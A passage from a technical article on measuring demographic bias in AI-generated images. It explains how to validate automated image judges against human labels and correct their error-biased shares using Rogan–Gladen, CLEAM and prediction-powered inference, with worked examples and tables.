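| FLUX.2-dev | 4.63 | 3.86 | 3.64 | 3.22 |
| Step1X-Edit | 3.90 | 2.97 | 3.46 | 3.18 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 4.60 | 4.12 | 3.59 | 3.19 |

Human annotators also found the main racial disparity. The VLMs detected lighter skin in 72–75% of the edited portraits of Indian and Black people and in 44% of those of White people, and the human scores for skin tone also differed significantly by race. But the VLMs overrated the edits by half a point to almost a full point. They also scored FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-Edit about equally, while people rated Qwen-Image-Edit clearly higher.

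The VLMs' skin tone scores differed from the human scores more than Seo and colleagues imply when they describe the scores for skin tone and other personal features as broadly similar. Measured from the no-change score of 3, the average lightening was 0.56 points in the VLMs' scores and 0.20 in the human scores. The human scores support the claim that editors lighten some groups more than others, but they suggest that the VLMs exaggerated the lightening.

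The check has other weaknesses. The VLMs' instructions stated the race of the person in the original photograph, which could have influenced their scores. The human scores are useful partly because the workers' questions didn't mention race, although the workers could see the original photograph. Seo and colleagues estimated 25 to 30 minutes for 100 images, or 15 to 18 seconds to answer five questions about each. Of the 30 workers, 17 were White and one was Asian. The paper gives no figure for how well the workers agreed.

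### Generated objects

*When Cars Have Stereotypes* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) audited images of objects instead of people. Its method, SODA, compares images generated from prompts such as "car for women" and "car for men". GPT-4o listed features such as colour and body type in 8,000 images from five generators. A co-author who hadn't worked on the method or the labelling checked 1,040 of these values and agreed with 92.3%. Most of the 80 disagreements concerned unclear boundaries between categories. The researchers also planted some wrong values, and the co-author caught all the obvious ones.

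This check is more careful than many audits of generated images of people have had, but the 1,040 values are not all independent, because they describe eight features in each of about 130 images. Those images cover only six of the 40 combinations of generator and object. The checker also marked GPT-4o's values as correct or incorrect, which probably produces more agreement than labelling the images without seeing its answers.

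The audit's conclusions depend on whether GPT-4o made different errors for "women" and "men", which the 92.3% accuracy figure doesn't show. A main finding is that in 26.6% of cases all 20 images had the same value for a feature, such as 20 rose gold laptops. If GPT-4o made random errors on 7.7% of values, it would label all 20 images correctly only about a fifth of the time, so the audit would miss many uniform sets. If it tended to call several shades of pink "rose gold", the audit would count some varied sets as uniform.

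Choi and colleagues also repeated GPT-4o's labelling of 600 images with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B. The three models' scores for how much each group's images differed from the neutral ones correlated at 0.86 to 0.90, so the ranking of the groups is unlikely to be peculiar to GPT-4o. The correlations don't confirm the size of the differences, though, because two models' scores would correlate perfectly even if one model's were always double the other's.

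### When the annotators missed something

People also overlook things, especially in long tasks. *Which Private Attributes Do VLMs Agree On and Predict Well?* (Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared three open VLMs with the human labels in VISPR, a collection of photographs annotated for private information. Three people had each labelled about 7,000 of the images, with one person checking each image for a long list of attributes.

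For each of five attributes, two people re-examined 50 photographs in which all three VLMs reported the attribute but the annotator hadn't marked it. The VLMs were right in 70% of the cases about whether the picture showed spectators, 64% of those about whether a person's age group was visible, and only 18% of those about whether gender was visible. Many of the VLMs' mistakes involved statues, drawings and dolls, which the two reviewers did not count as people.

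Such slips can make a good judge look bad when a group is rare. Suppose a single annotator mislabels 2% of the women and 2% of the men in the 200 randomly chosen CEO images. The annotator would then label about 20 women and four men as women. A perfect judge would label the four men correctly and so appear to have a sensitivity of only 84%. A majority vote among three such annotators would almost eliminate the problem.

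Re-examining disputed images also helps, but Hrynenko and colleagues did so only where the VLMs had reported something the annotators had not. This check can change human labels only to match the VLMs. An auditor who corrects labels this way should also re-examine images where only the annotators reported something, and a random sample of images on which the VLM and annotator agreed.

### An adequate validation sample

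For an audit that compares groups across prompts or generators, the validation should meet these conditions:

1. The auditor states whose perception counts, recruits annotators from that population and publishes their backgrounds.
2. The sample comes from the audited generators and prompts, and includes images that the judge left unlabelled or a filter removed.
3. The auditor samples separately by the judge's label within each prompt or group of similar prompts, and weights the results.
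4. At least three people label each image independently, without seeing the prompt or the judge's answer. They have the same options as the judge, including "unclear".
5. The comparison uses the final labels that enter the share. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) gives the reason: most individual steps can be correct while the way they combine is not. In an image audit, those steps include finding the face, cropping it and interpreting the judge's reply.
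6. The auditor publishes the individual answers and the number of errors in each direction, by group and by prompt, with confidence intervals.

The sample size should depend on the difference that the audit reports. In the example of nurses and engineers, labelling 100 random images per prompt would measure the false stereotype of 13.5 points to within about 8 points, which is enough to detect it. A false stereotype of 5 points would need several times as many images. Auditors can't label that many for each of 100 occupations, but they can compare occupations that the generator mostly fills with men against those it mostly fills with women.

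For the CEO prompt alone, people could label all 234 images that the judge called women and a random 500 of the rest. This would give an almost exact count of the men the judge mislabelled and put its sensitivity between roughly 80% and 95%. With three people per image, the 2,202 labels would cost about $73 at ten seconds each and $12 an hour.

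## Correcting a share when the error rates are known

An auditor who has measured how often the judge errs can use those rates to correct the count. The misclassification formula converts a true share into a measured one. Solving it for the true share gives:

corrected share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the invented CEO images, this is (0.117 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.087/0.87, which gives the true share of 10%. The numerator subtracts the judge's 3% false positive rate, and the denominator scales up what is left. The correction applies only to the total, so it doesn't show which 54 of the 234 people labelled as women are men.

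The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen correction, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Chen and colleagues note that recent uses have been mainly medical, such as estimating the prevalence of COVID-19. Lee and colleagues adapted it to language models that judge other models' answers. The correction works only if sensitivity and specificity sum to more than 1, meaning the judge does better than chance.

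### CLEAM, a test on image generators

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung had already derived the same formula for image generators in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023), where they call their method CLEAM. They apparently did so independently, since they don't cite Rogan and Gladen. They also had people label the generated images, so they could compare the corrected shares with the true ones.

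Two of their three generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, are generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type that can produce faces without a prompt. Crowd workers labelled about 9,000 images from each GAN and about 2,000 from the third generator, Stable Diffusion. Four workers labelled each image, and the majority answer counted as the truth. The researchers discarded images that the workers found unidentifiable (3% of the GAN images and 1% of the Stable Diffusion images), which makes the test easier than an audit with many unclear figures.

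By the workers' labels, 64.2% of the StyleGAN2 images showed women. Four classifiers labelled the same images:

| Classifier | Women labelled correctly | Men labelled correctly | Measured share of women | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 98.3% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 93.8% | 97.5% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 93.2% | 97.6% | 59.6% | 63.4% |
| VGG-16 | 80.1% | 91.9% | 53.2% | 63.6% |

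ResNet-18 was about 97% accurate, yet its measured share was 3.2 percentage points too low, which Teo and colleagues report as a 4.98% error relative to the true share. When measured with VGG-16, a generator that draws nearly two-thirds women looked almost balanced. The four measured shares differ by up to eight percentage points, but the corrected shares are all within one point of the true share.

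The first row can be reproduced as (0.610 − 0.017) / (0.947 − 0.017) = 0.638. The VGG-16 row's printed error rates give 62.6% instead of 63.6%, but 62.6% is still far closer to the true share than 53.2%.

For Stable Diffusion, CLIP judged images from prompts asking for a photo with the face of "an individual", "a human being", "one person" or "a person". The true share of women was 18.6% for "an individual" and 54.8% for "a person". For "an individual", CLIP measured 20.3%, and the published corrected share is 18.7%. The printed error rates give 18.3% instead, a difference too large to come from rounding. A specificity of 98.0% rather than the printed 97.5% would give 18.7%. Either way, the correction removes most of the error.

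### Were the published gains real?

Teo and colleagues argue that errors of this size cast doubt on reported progress in making generators fairer. The importance weighting method was reported to improve gender balance by 2.35%, and two later methods were reported to improve it by a further 0.32% and 0.75%. All three gains are smaller than ResNet-18's error of 4.98%.

Comparing the gains with the 4.98% error overstates the problem, because that figure is the error in a single share, while a gain is the difference between two shares measured with the same classifier. If the error rates are constant across generators, they can shrink this difference but can't create one. The 0.32% gain is only about 0.14 percentage points, so an auditor would need nearly a million images from each generator to distinguish it from chance.

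Teo and colleagues' retest supports this reading. They trained one generator with importance weighting and one without, then measured how strongly each favoured one gender or hair colour over another.

| | Without weighting | With weighting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger gender group, measured | 72.7% | 68.0% | 4.7 points |
| Larger gender group, corrected | 73.8% | 69.0% | 4.8 points |
| Larger hair-colour group, measured | 72.9% | 71.6% | 1.3 points |
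| Larger hair-colour group, corrected | 80.3% | 78.5% | 1.8 points |

The correction slightly increases both gains, as expected if the classifier erred equally often on both generators' images. It has a larger effect on the estimate of the remaining imbalance. The hair-colour classifier was only 88% accurate, and its errors made the imbalance look about seven points smaller in both generators.

### How precise is a corrected share?

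The corrected share depends on three estimates, and each adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance as:

variance = (A + B + C) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

- A = measured share × (1 − measured share) / number of images the judge labelled
- B = (1 − true share)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / number of men labelled by people
- C = (true share)² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / number of women labelled by people

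The auditor uses the corrected share in place of the true one. The formula assumes that the human-labelled images are separate from those used to calculate the measured share.

Suppose people label 200 additional CEO images, 20 of women and 180 of men, and the judge's error rates on these images equal its true error rates. The 95% margin of error is about 3.4 points, so the auditor would report 10% with an interval from 6.6% to 13.4%. An auditor who treated the error rates as exactly known would drop B and C and report a margin of 1.6 points.

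Because most of the images show men, uncertainty about specificity (B) contributes 58% of the variance, even though people labelled nine times as many images of men as of women. Generating more images reduces only A, so even with unlimited images the margin would still be about 3.0 points unless people labelled more of them.

For the same reason, a balanced validation set is a poor choice here. With 100 women and 100 men, the margin would grow to 3.9 points. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of human labels, which here works out to about 39 women and 161 men. That split lowers the margin only from 3.40 to 3.35 points, so a random sample is already close to the best split.

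Teo and colleagues treat the error rates as known. Their 95% intervals missed the true share in five of the 16 tests on GAN images, although they should average less than one miss in 16. The tests reuse the same images, so the misses aren't independent, but the intervals are probably too narrow. The uncorrected intervals missed in all 16 tests.

Small samples need a further adjustment, because a judge that labels all 20 women correctly would otherwise appear to have a sensitivity of 100%. Lee and colleagues' interval adds one imaginary correct label and one imaginary wrong label for each gender. It also adjusts the measured share in a similar way and shifts the centre slightly. For the CEO images, the interval runs from 6.5% to 14.0%. In their simulations with 1,000 cases and 200 human labels, intervals of this kind contained the true share about 95% of the time, whatever that share was.

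A correction can also make the estimate worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, cites a 2003 result from veterinary epidemiology showing that a corrected share can have a larger average squared error than the raw one. In the CEO audit, the raw share is typically off by about 1.8 points, nearly all of it bias. The corrected share is typically off by 1.7 points with 200 human labels and by 2.3 with 100. With 100 labels, correcting would still give the auditor an interval that better reflects the uncertainty, but the raw share would usually be closer to the truth.

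### Weak judges and negative shares

Because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1 (Youden's index), any error in the numerator grows as the judge gets worse. An error of one point becomes 1.15 points at an index of 0.87 and ten points at an index of 0.10. A judge with an index of zero gives the label "woman" to men as often as to women, so no formula can recover the true share from its measured share.

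The table shows the margin of error for the CEO images with 2,000 machine labels and the same 200 human labels.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's index | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.87 | ±3.4 points |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | ±6.6 points |
| 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.48 | ±10.5 points |
| Human labels alone | | | ±4.2 points |

With either of the two weaker judges, the auditor would do better to ignore the 2,000 machine labels and report the share among the 200 images that people labelled. Lee and colleagues derive the general condition under which a corrected judge beats human labels alone. None of the seven language-model judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbots' answers, was accurate enough to meet it. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Judging which of two answers people prefer is much harder than labelling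 gender in a clear portrait, so good gender judges should often meet the condition.

The weakest judge's interval runs from −0.5% to 20.5%, although a share can't be negative. The corrected share itself also falls below zero whenever the measured share is lower than the assumed false positive rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audited whether language models recommend items that exist in a catalogue, and corrected for the judge's errors separately in each of three catalogues. For the film catalogue MovieLens, for example, it estimated the judge's specificity from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The paper kept the raw rates as its main result.

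Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0 and 1, which is reasonable for the final report, but the auditor should look at the corrected share before cutting it off. If the judge labelled none of 200 construction workers as women, a specificity of 0.97 would give a corrected share of −3.4%. A judge that mislabelled 3% of men as women would label none of 200 men that way only about 0.2% of the time, so the negative share is good evidence that the assumed specificity is wrong for construction workers.

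### Three or more categories

With several categories, the auditor has one equation for each label. In the earlier example, the judge reported 64.4% White, 19.6% Black and 16.0% Latino people. Its confusion matrix gives these equations for the true shares W, B and L:

0.95 W + 0.02 B + 0.35 L = 0.644

0.00 W + 0.93 B + 0.05 L = 0.196

0.05 W + 0.05 B + 0.60 L = 0.160

Solving them together, which is the same as inverting the matrix, recovers 60% White, 20% Black and 20% Latino. The solution for the Latino share is:

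L = 1.73 × measured Latino − 0.09 × measured White − 0.09 × measured Black

An error of one point in the measured Latino share, taken from the other two, therefore becomes 1.8 points after the correction.

The two-category formula also gives the right Latino share here, because the judge labels 5% of White people and 5% of Black people as Latino. It wouldn't work for the White share, because the judge's specificity for "White" depends on the mix of groups the auditor is trying to measure.

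Teo and colleagues give the three-category version but test only attributes with two categories. Lee and colleagues tested a six-category version on the simulated review scores mentioned earlier, using 200 cases with known scores. The correction lowered the number of "weak accept" papers from 312 to 264, close to the true 250. But the standard error rose from 2.4 papers to 11.8, because the correction relied on small samples for each category. For scales with rare categories, Lee and colleagues suggest merging categories or assuming that the judge confuses only neighbouring ones.

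The equations become nearly useless when a judge labels two groups almost the same way. LLaVA-1.5 labelled only 8% of Southeast Asian faces correctly in close crops. If it also labelled 3% of everyone else Southeast Asian, an error of one percentage point in the measured Southeast Asian share would become an error of 20 points in the corrected share. Merging the East and Southeast Asian categories would avoid the problem.

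### Do error rates transfer?

Measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them would save a great deal of labelling. Auditors can do this with the Rogan–Gladen correction if the judge's error rate on women is the same in the labelled set as in the audited set, and likewise for its error rate on men. The share of women may differ between the sets. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this by changing the mix of true labels while keeping the judge's error rates fixed, and the correction's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points. An auditor could therefore measure error rates on a balanced set and use them to correct the result for a generator that shows 10% women.

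Error rates measured on one set of images may not hold for another, so they need to be tested. Teo and colleagues measured them on photographs of real celebrities, then checked them against the human-labelled GAN images. The rates for gender and hair colour differed by less than two percentage points between the two sets. CLIP labelled 97.5% of men correctly in the photographs and 97% to 98% in Stable Diffusion's images, depending on the prompt.

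This result is encouraging, but it comes from an easy case. The GANs were trained on the same collection of celebrity photographs, and every Stable Diffusion prompt asked for a face without mentioning an occupation. Even small differences in error rates matter when a group is rare. In the CEO audit, a one-point error in specificity changes the corrected share of women by about one point, while a one-point error in sensitivity changes it by only about 0.1 points.

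Suppose the auditor used Gemini's accuracy on the Casual Conversations photographs, 94.2% for women and 99.2% for men, to correct the hypothetical judge's result. The corrected share would be (0.117 − 0.008) / (0.942 − 0.008), or 11.7%, which is the same as the raw share and has the same error.

Comparisons between prompts are more fragile. In the earlier example of nurses and engineers, the judge's errors created a false stereotype. Averaged over both prompts, the judge's sensitivity is 0.89 and its specificity 0.945. Applying these averages to each prompt gives the following result:

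| | Nurse | Engineer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share of women | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Measured share | 54% | 40.5% | 13.5 points |
| Corrected with average error rates | 58.1% | 41.9% | 16.2 points |
| Corrected with each prompt's own rates | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Correcting with the average error rates gives the right share for the two prompts combined but enlarges the false stereotype. Whenever an auditor applies the same error rates to two prompts, the correction divides the measured gap between them by Youden's index, so it enlarges the gap whether or not the gap is real.

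Fiedler found the same problem in real data, with judges that checked two language models' answers to exam questions. In biology, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but it was 12.7 points behind according to the raw labels of one judge, Mistral Large. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from −49.3 to −19.4. Correcting each model with its own error rates gave an estimate of −0.2 points, but with an interval from −63.5 to +52.8. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, with an index of 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

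These judges were far worse than a good gender judge, so errors this large should be rare in an image audit. But the mathematics results suggest that auditors shouldn't rely on a significance test to decide whether to use the same error rates for both models. On mathematics, Mistral Large's index didn't differ significantly between the two models, and the models' true accuracies were almost equal. Correcting both with the same error rates still moved the estimated difference between them from −4.6 points to −8.9.

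Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's index for each model compared, along with the difference between the indexes and its confidence interval. An auditor of generated images could do the same for each generator and each group of similar prompts. Lee and colleagues suggest correcting each group with its own error rates before combining the results, which requires more human labels. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is usually more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction when people label a random sample of the audited images. The Rogan–Gladen correction is most useful when the labelled images have a different mix of people from the audited ones.

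### When the auditor knows the error rates only roughly

An auditor who can't label the audited images may still have a plausible range for each error rate, perhaps from tests on similar pictures. The corrected share rises with the assumed specificity and falls with the assumed sensitivity, so its lowest and highest values come from opposite ends of the two ranges. Suppose the invented judge's sensitivity lies between 0.85 and 0.95 and its specificity between 0.94 and 0.99:

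lowest share = (0.117 + 0.94 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.94 − 1) = 6.4%

highest share = (0.117 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.99 − 1) = 12.7%

Most of this range comes from uncertainty about specificity. If the auditor knew that specificity was 0.97, the range would narrow to 9.5–10.6%. Knowing instead that sensitivity was 0.90 would narrow it only to 6.8–12.0%. An auditor who can label only a few images should therefore check those the judge labelled as women, since they include all its false positives.

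The bounds leave out sampling error. Using the ends of the measured share's 95% interval, 10.3% and 13.1%, widens the range to 4.8–14.4%. Unlike a confidence interval, the range does not show which values inside it are more likely, and it is only as reliable as the assumed limits on the error rates.

The measured share also limits what the error rates can be. Apart from sampling error, the judge's specificity must be at least 88.3%, because a judge with lower specificity would label more than the measured 11.7% of images as women even if every image showed a man. The auditor can also calculate how inaccurate the judge would have to be to change the conclusion. If women made up 31% of the pictured CEOs, as they do among US chief executives, the judge must have missed at least 62% of those women.

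## Combining a small human sample with many machine labels

If people label a random 200 of an audit's images, the share of women they count is already an unbiased estimate, though an imprecise one. If they count 20 women among 200 CEO images, the estimate is 10%, with a 95% margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. The judge's estimate of 11.7% comes from 2,000 images and has a much smaller margin of error, but it is biased.

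Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the human sample to measure how far off the judge is, then shifts the judge's share by that amount:

PPI estimate = judge's share over all images + average of (human label − judge's label) in the human sample

A label is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. Each woman the judge labels as a man contributes +1 to the average, each man it labels as a woman contributes −1, and each correct label contributes 0. Suppose people label 200 CEO images separate from the 2,000, and the judge mislabels 2 of the 20 women and 5 of the 180 men. The correction is (2 − 5)/200, or −1.5 points, and the estimate is 11.7 − 1.5 = 10.2%.

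Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced PPI in *Science* in 2023. Lee and colleagues list the same formula under a plainer name, the difference estimator.

### Why the judge's bias drops out

Averaged over all the random samples that the auditor could have drawn, the correction equals the true share minus the judge's share. Adding it to the judge's share leaves the true share:

judge's share + (true share − judge's share) = true share

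The result holds whatever causes the judge's errors, because the same errors occur in both parts of the formula. The judge may mistake women in suits for men, for example, or share a stereotype with the generator. The auditor doesn't need to know the judge's sensitivity or specificity, or assume that they stay the same across prompts. Images the judge labels "cannot tell" can also count as 0, because the correction adds back the women among them, as long as the human sample includes such images.

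The sample has to be random. If an auditor instead used a balanced set of 100 women and 100 men, the judge would mislabel 10 women and 3 men. The correction would then be +3.5 points and the estimate 15.2%, which is further from the truth than the raw share. Lee and colleagues show the same failure in simulations where the true share differed between the human-labelled set and the audited set. The Rogan–Gladen correction stayed unbiased in those simulations because the judge's error rates were constant.

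PPI also treats the human labels as correct. If a single annotator mislabelled 2% of women and 2% of men, the estimate would converge to 11.6%, close to the judge's uncorrected estimate. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, have a second, more careful reviewer check a random part of the human sample, and use those checks to correct the rest. In their experiments on partly simulated text data, this cut the typical error by 10–17% compared with using the reviewer's labels alone.

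### What the machine labels are worth

The estimate has two sources of sampling error:

variance = judge's share × (1 − judge's share) / machine-labelled images + (proportion mislabelled − correction²) / human-labelled images

For the CEO images, the variance is 0.117 × 0.883/2,000 + (0.035 − 0.015²)/200, which gives a margin of error of ±2.9 points. Matching that with human labels alone would take about 400 images, so adding the 2,000 machine labels reduces the margin about as much as adding 200 human labels. Generating more images for the model to label helps little, since even an unlimited number would only reduce the margin to ±2.6 points.

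A bad judge makes the second term larger without biasing the estimate, sometimes so much larger that the auditor would do better to use the human labels alone. According to *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025), PPI with plenty of machine labels is more precise than human labels alone when the differences between human and machine labels vary less than the human labels do. On the CEO images, a judge that mislabelled more than about 9% would usually not meet this condition.

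PPI++, a later version, avoids the problem by giving the judge a weight:

PPI++ estimate = human share + weight × (judge's share over all images − judge's share in the human sample)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased. In the example, the judge labelled 23 of the 200 images as women, or 11.5%, compared with 11.7% of the 2,000. The best weight is about 0.7, so the estimate is 10.0 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 10.1%. The margin falls to ±2.6 points. Matching that with human labels alone would take about 500 images.

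The next table adds PPI and PPI++ to the earlier comparison of three judges. Human labels alone give ±4.2 points throughout.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.97 | ±3.4 | ±3.0 | ±2.6 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | ±6.6 | ±4.8 | ±3.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.88 | ±10.5 | ±5.5 | ±3.9 |

(The first PPI margin is ±3.0 instead of ±2.9 because the sample in the example contained slightly fewer errors than the judge's error rates imply.)

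With the worst judge, PPI++ is barely better than human labels alone, but it isn't worse. In general, the value of the machine labels depends on r, the correlation between human and machine labels. The variance formula in Chen and colleagues implies that, with the best weight:

equivalent human labels = human labels / (1 − r² × machine-labelled images / all images)

The invented judge has an r of 0.81, which gives the 500 above. At r = 0.5, 200 human labels would be worth only about 260.

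Chen and colleagues also derive an efficient estimator, meaning that no other standard estimator is more precise in large samples. In the human sample, 18 of the 23 images that the judge labelled "woman" did show women, as did 2 of the 177 that it labelled "man". The auditor therefore counts every image labelled "woman" as 18/23 of a woman and every image labelled "man" as 2/177, then averages over all 2,200 images. The result is 10.1%, the same as for PPI++. Chen and colleagues prove that the two estimators are equivalent in large samples when there are only two labels.

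Correction methods can differ on longer scales. In one simulation, the judge gave scores from 1 to 3 and the true scores were continuous. All the corrected intervals were valid, but the narrowest came from estimating the average true score separately for each of the judge's scores, or from fitting a flexible curve. An auditor of skin tone could likewise calculate the average human rating for each Monk tone the judge assigns, which would help if the judge avoids both ends of the scale.

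### Tests on text

The main comparisons between these methods come from simulations and judges of text, so they show how the statistics behave but not how large the gain would be for images.

Chen and colleagues simulated 2,000 cases with 20, 100 or 200 human labels and judges whose sensitivity and specificity ranged from 0.6 to 0.8. Intervals based on the judge's raw share usually missed the true share, while intervals from all the corrected methods contained it close to the intended 90% of the time. PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than PPI intervals. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. A good gender judge is far more accurate than that, so the choice of method would matter less in most image audits.

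GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 then predicted which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. Each of the three chatbot pairs had 414 to 494 human votes, and a random tenth of the votes served as the human sample.

| Method | Width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++, efficient estimator, maximum likelihood | 27–30 points |
| PPI | 35–44 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 points |

PPI++ clearly beats Rogan–Gladen here. But the 41 to 49 human votes in each sample should alone give intervals 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges' labels seem to have added no precision. The judges' sensitivity and specificity summed to between 1.14 and 1.46, where chance would give 1.

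Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, report a more useful judge. They tested their software library, GLIDE, on 568 conversations that experts had labelled as safe or risky. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled 65.5% as risky, compared with about 52.5% for the experts. With 100 expert labels, the corrected intervals had the right coverage and were as narrow as those from 143 to 157 expert labels alone, depending on how the researchers chose which conversations to label. The formula above predicts 140 expert labels, given the correlation of 0.59 between the judge and the experts.

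### One human sample for several generators

Auditors can't reuse a PPI correction from one generator for another, even if the judge's error rates never change, because the correction also depends on the share of women in the images. For the CEO images, the correction is −1.7 points on average. For a generator that shows equal numbers of women and men, the judge measures 46.5% women, so the right correction is +3.5 points. Reusing the CEO correction would give 44.8%.

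Fiedler shows that if PPI++ is adapted so that one human sample can be reused, its weight has to remove the bias instead of minimising the variance. The only weight that removes the bias is 1 divided by Youden's index, and with that weight PPI++ becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction. An auditor who reuses one human sample is therefore assuming that the error rates are constant, whichever formula they use.

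In Fiedler's comparison of two language models on exam questions, this assumption reversed the result for biology. Using a separate human sample for each model worked better. The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. The PPI++ column uses the same total number of human labels as the shared correction.

| Subject | True difference | Raw | Rogan–Gladen, shared sample | PPI++, separate samples |
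|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 (−7.7 to +10.3) |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 (−4.9 to +13.3) |

PPI++ came closer to the true difference than the shared correction did in all four subjects, but its interval for biology does not contain it. Fiedler split the questions only once into a human-labelled third and a test set, and with a judge this weak PPI++ relies mostly on that third, so an unlucky split could explain the miss. The raw difference for law is almost exactly right only because the judge overrated both models by nearly the same amount, about 39 points.

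Suppose the true share of women is 10% for one image generator and 15% for another, and an auditor has 2,000 machine labels and 200 human labels for each. PPI++ would estimate the 5-point difference with a margin of error of ±3.9 points, just enough to detect it. With human labels alone, the margin would be ±6.5 points.

Repeated audits of the same generator need more caution because each one adds to the risk of a false alarm. If an auditor checks 14 successive versions and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 51%. Merad and colleagues include a method that keeps the overall false-alarm rate fixed, but it produces wider intervals.

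### From text to images

No published audit of demographic bias in generated images seems to use PPI yet. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) combines human and machine ratings of generated images, but the ratings measure how well an image matches its prompt. *Correcting the Measurement Errors of AI-Assisted Labeling in Image Analysis*, by Rister Portinari Maranca, Chung and colleagues, applies a closely related correction to images used in social science and finds that ignoring even the small errors of an accurate labelling system can lead to substantial bias. Zhu and Gligorić (2026) say in *Paying for Too Many Tokens?* that the correction in that study needed only a few hundred human labels to produce valid intervals.

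Zhu and Gligorić's study used PPI on videos. GPT-4o-mini assigned each TikTok video one of 18 hashtags, and the study treated the hashtag chosen by the video's creator as correct. GPT-4o-mini put 10.7% of the videos under "funnyvideos", when the true share was 5.0%. PPI lowered this estimate to 7.0%, with an interval from 3.1% to 11.0%. For "anime", GPT-4o-mini's estimate of 4.0% was already close to the true 4.4%, and PPI moved it to 6.8%. PPI removes bias on average, but when a judge is already nearly right about a small group, noise in the correction can make the estimate less accurate.

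Some audits have already collected the human labels that PPI needs. Mucher and colleagues had people label a random sample of 300 images, but used the labels only to calculate kappa. About 33 of those images would be Imagen 4 Fast's portraits of people in various occupations, where the audit reports that White people are overrepresented by 20%. If the judge, Gemini, was wrong about whether the person was White in 10% of these portraits, PPI would give a margin of roughly ±11 points. That would be enough to confirm an excess of 20 points, and to correct for Gemini's tendency to label as Hispanic some people whom the human labellers saw as White. But the audit has 450 combinations of prompt and generator, more than it has human labels, so PPI couldn't correct the results for individual occupations or cities.

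### Many prompts, few images each

When each prompt has only 20 images, it is often best to drop the judge and have people label every image. Fifty occupations with 20 images each make 1,000 images, and three human labels per image would cost about $100 at the labelling speed and pay assumed earlier.

Larger audits can apply one correction to a group of similar prompts instead of correcting each prompt separately. This gives the right average for the group but can leave errors in the differences between its prompts. In the earlier example of nurses and engineers, a single correction adds 2.75 points to both measured shares, so the false stereotype, a gap of 13.5 points, remains. With 1,000 images and 100 human labels per prompt, separate PPI corrections would bring the expected gap to zero, with a margin of ±8.8 points, compared with ±13.9 points for human labels alone.

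A statistical model that borrows information across prompts could give narrower intervals. However, *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025), which is about auditing classifiers when subgroups are small, warns that an earlier model of this kind can give very precise but biased results when its assumptions fail.

The auditor also has to decide whether the result describes only these prompts or occupations in general. Suppose an audit covers 50 randomly chosen occupations with 40 images each, and the share of women varies between occupations with a standard deviation of 25 points. Treating the 2,000 images as independent gives a margin of about ±2 points. For occupations in general, the margin is at least ±6.9 points, because the audit sampled only 50 of them. An interval for occupations in general should therefore treat each prompt as one cluster.

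### Rare groups

If women made up 1% of the CEO images, a random sample of 200 would contain about two women, and 13% of samples would contain none. Because the judge's false positives would outnumber the women, PPI would have a margin of ±2.5 points, compared with ±1.4 for human labels alone. PPI++ would reduce the weight on the machine labels to about 0.2 and give a margin of ±1.2 points. All of these margins would be unreliable because they depend on about two images of women.

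Sampling by the judge's label is better. The judge would label about 77 of the 2,000 images as women. People could check all 77, find 18 women, and then label 123 of the remaining 1,923 images. If they found no women there, up to about 2.4% of the remainder could still show women the judge missed, so the overall share would lie between 0.9% and about 3.2%.

For the original CEO images, the efficient estimator also works with this kind of sample. In the earlier example with 100 images from each label, people saw 77 women among the images labelled "woman" and 1 among those labelled "man". The estimated share of women is therefore (234 × 0.77 + 1,766 × 0.01)/2,000, or 9.9%, with a margin of about ±2.3 points. A random sample of the same size gives a margin of ±2.6 points.

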